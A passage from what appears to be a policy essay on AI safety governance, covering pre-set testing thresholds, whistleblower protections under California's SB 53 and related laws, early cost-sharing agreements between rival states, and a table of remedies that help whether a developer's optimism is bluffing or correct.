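The company may still revise the threshold when the delay becomes expensive, as developers have done with their safety frameworks. It could make revisions harder by agreeing that they take effect only after six months and never apply to a model already in testing. But some revisions are necessary. Anthropic's tests for automated research had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so a threshold based on them would have been little use. A firm threshold also gives the company a stronger reason to skip the test,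 so thresholds work best when testing is automatic.

### Protecting people who bring bad news

In Bénabou's model of collective denial, groups gain by protecting dissenters before bad news arrives, because afterwards nobody wants to listen. California's SB 53 has provided some of that protection by law since January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law extends the state's existing protections to reports of catastrophic risk, requires internal reporting channels, and lets employees report critical compliance failures directly to the authorities. The law covers only people whose employment contracts are under California law, and the level of protection varies by tier. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to post notices of employees' rights, but thinks the law falls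 short.

One weakness of California's law is its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and must come from a listed cause, such as a biological weapon or loss of control. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends leaving the causes open, and ideally protecting reports of any "dangers to public health and safety", as New York does. California's definition might not cover an employee's fear that a model could do mass harm by manipulating people. The European Union's code of practice does list harmful manipulation. The code's safety chapter also covers whistleblower protection and applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*.

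The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who raise concerns inside or outside the company (Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). But a federal law that overrode state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have, might remove California's whistleblower rules without replacing them.

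Whistleblowers are most useful against bluffing, because they can reveal a failed test the company has hidden. When a whole team sincerely believes its system is safe, there may be nobody to blow the whistle. A lone doubter may have only a different interpretation of results the regulator has already seen. The law can punish a company for retaliating against that person, but it can't make colleagues take the warning seriously.

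### Agreeing on rules before anyone knows who will benefit

In the earlier bargaining experiment, pairs settled more often if they read the evidence before learning which side they were on. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) suggests that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but so much smaller that a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues found that pairs were less likely to settle when one had previously won and the other had lost, which also suggests that it helps to negotiate early.

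Babcock and colleagues point out that people in a real accident know from the start whether they hit someone or got hit. The United States and China also know which of them leads in AI chips, but they don't know which will have the first serious accident, so they could agree now on how to investigate one. They could also agree on how to share future costs. Take the two states that each gain 8 from a safety programme costing 10, and suppose each has an even chance of being ahead in five years. If they agree now that whichever is ahead then will pay 7 and the other 3, each expects to pay 5 and gain 3 overall.

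Once the leader is known, it may regret the deal and try to renegotiate. It still nets 1 from the deal, which is more than it would get with no programme, but it may no longer believe that. The deal would therefore need a penalty for leaving, such as a deposit that the other side keeps.

### Remedies that need no diagnosis

Regulators will rarely know whether an optimist is self-deceived, bluffing or right, so they have reason to prefer remedies that are useful in all three cases.

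| Remedy | If the optimist is bluffing | If the optimist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safety effort | Leaves less to gain by lying | Wastes less money |
| Independent tests by default | Can expose the lie | Can show that the optimist is right |
| Thresholds set in advance | Make it harder to excuse a bad result | Cost little unless there is a false alarm |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff reveal what the company knows | Brings some mistaken reports |
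| Rules agreed early | Leave less to gain by feigning indifference | May impose needless costs |
| Listing one's own weaknesses | Does nothing, since the bluffer knows them | Takes an hour or so |

Independent tests combined with thresholds do well in both columns, because a developer bears the full cost of caution only when the evidence is worrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing a project costs 10 and a test costs 1, and that the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If a pause is always required, the developer of a safe system pays 10. If a pause is required only after a worrying test result, that developer pays 1.5 on average, and the rule still stops 90 percent of dangerous systems. A developer that sincerely expects to pass should prefer the second rule, and one that is bluffing would find it awkward to explain why it opposes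 that rule.
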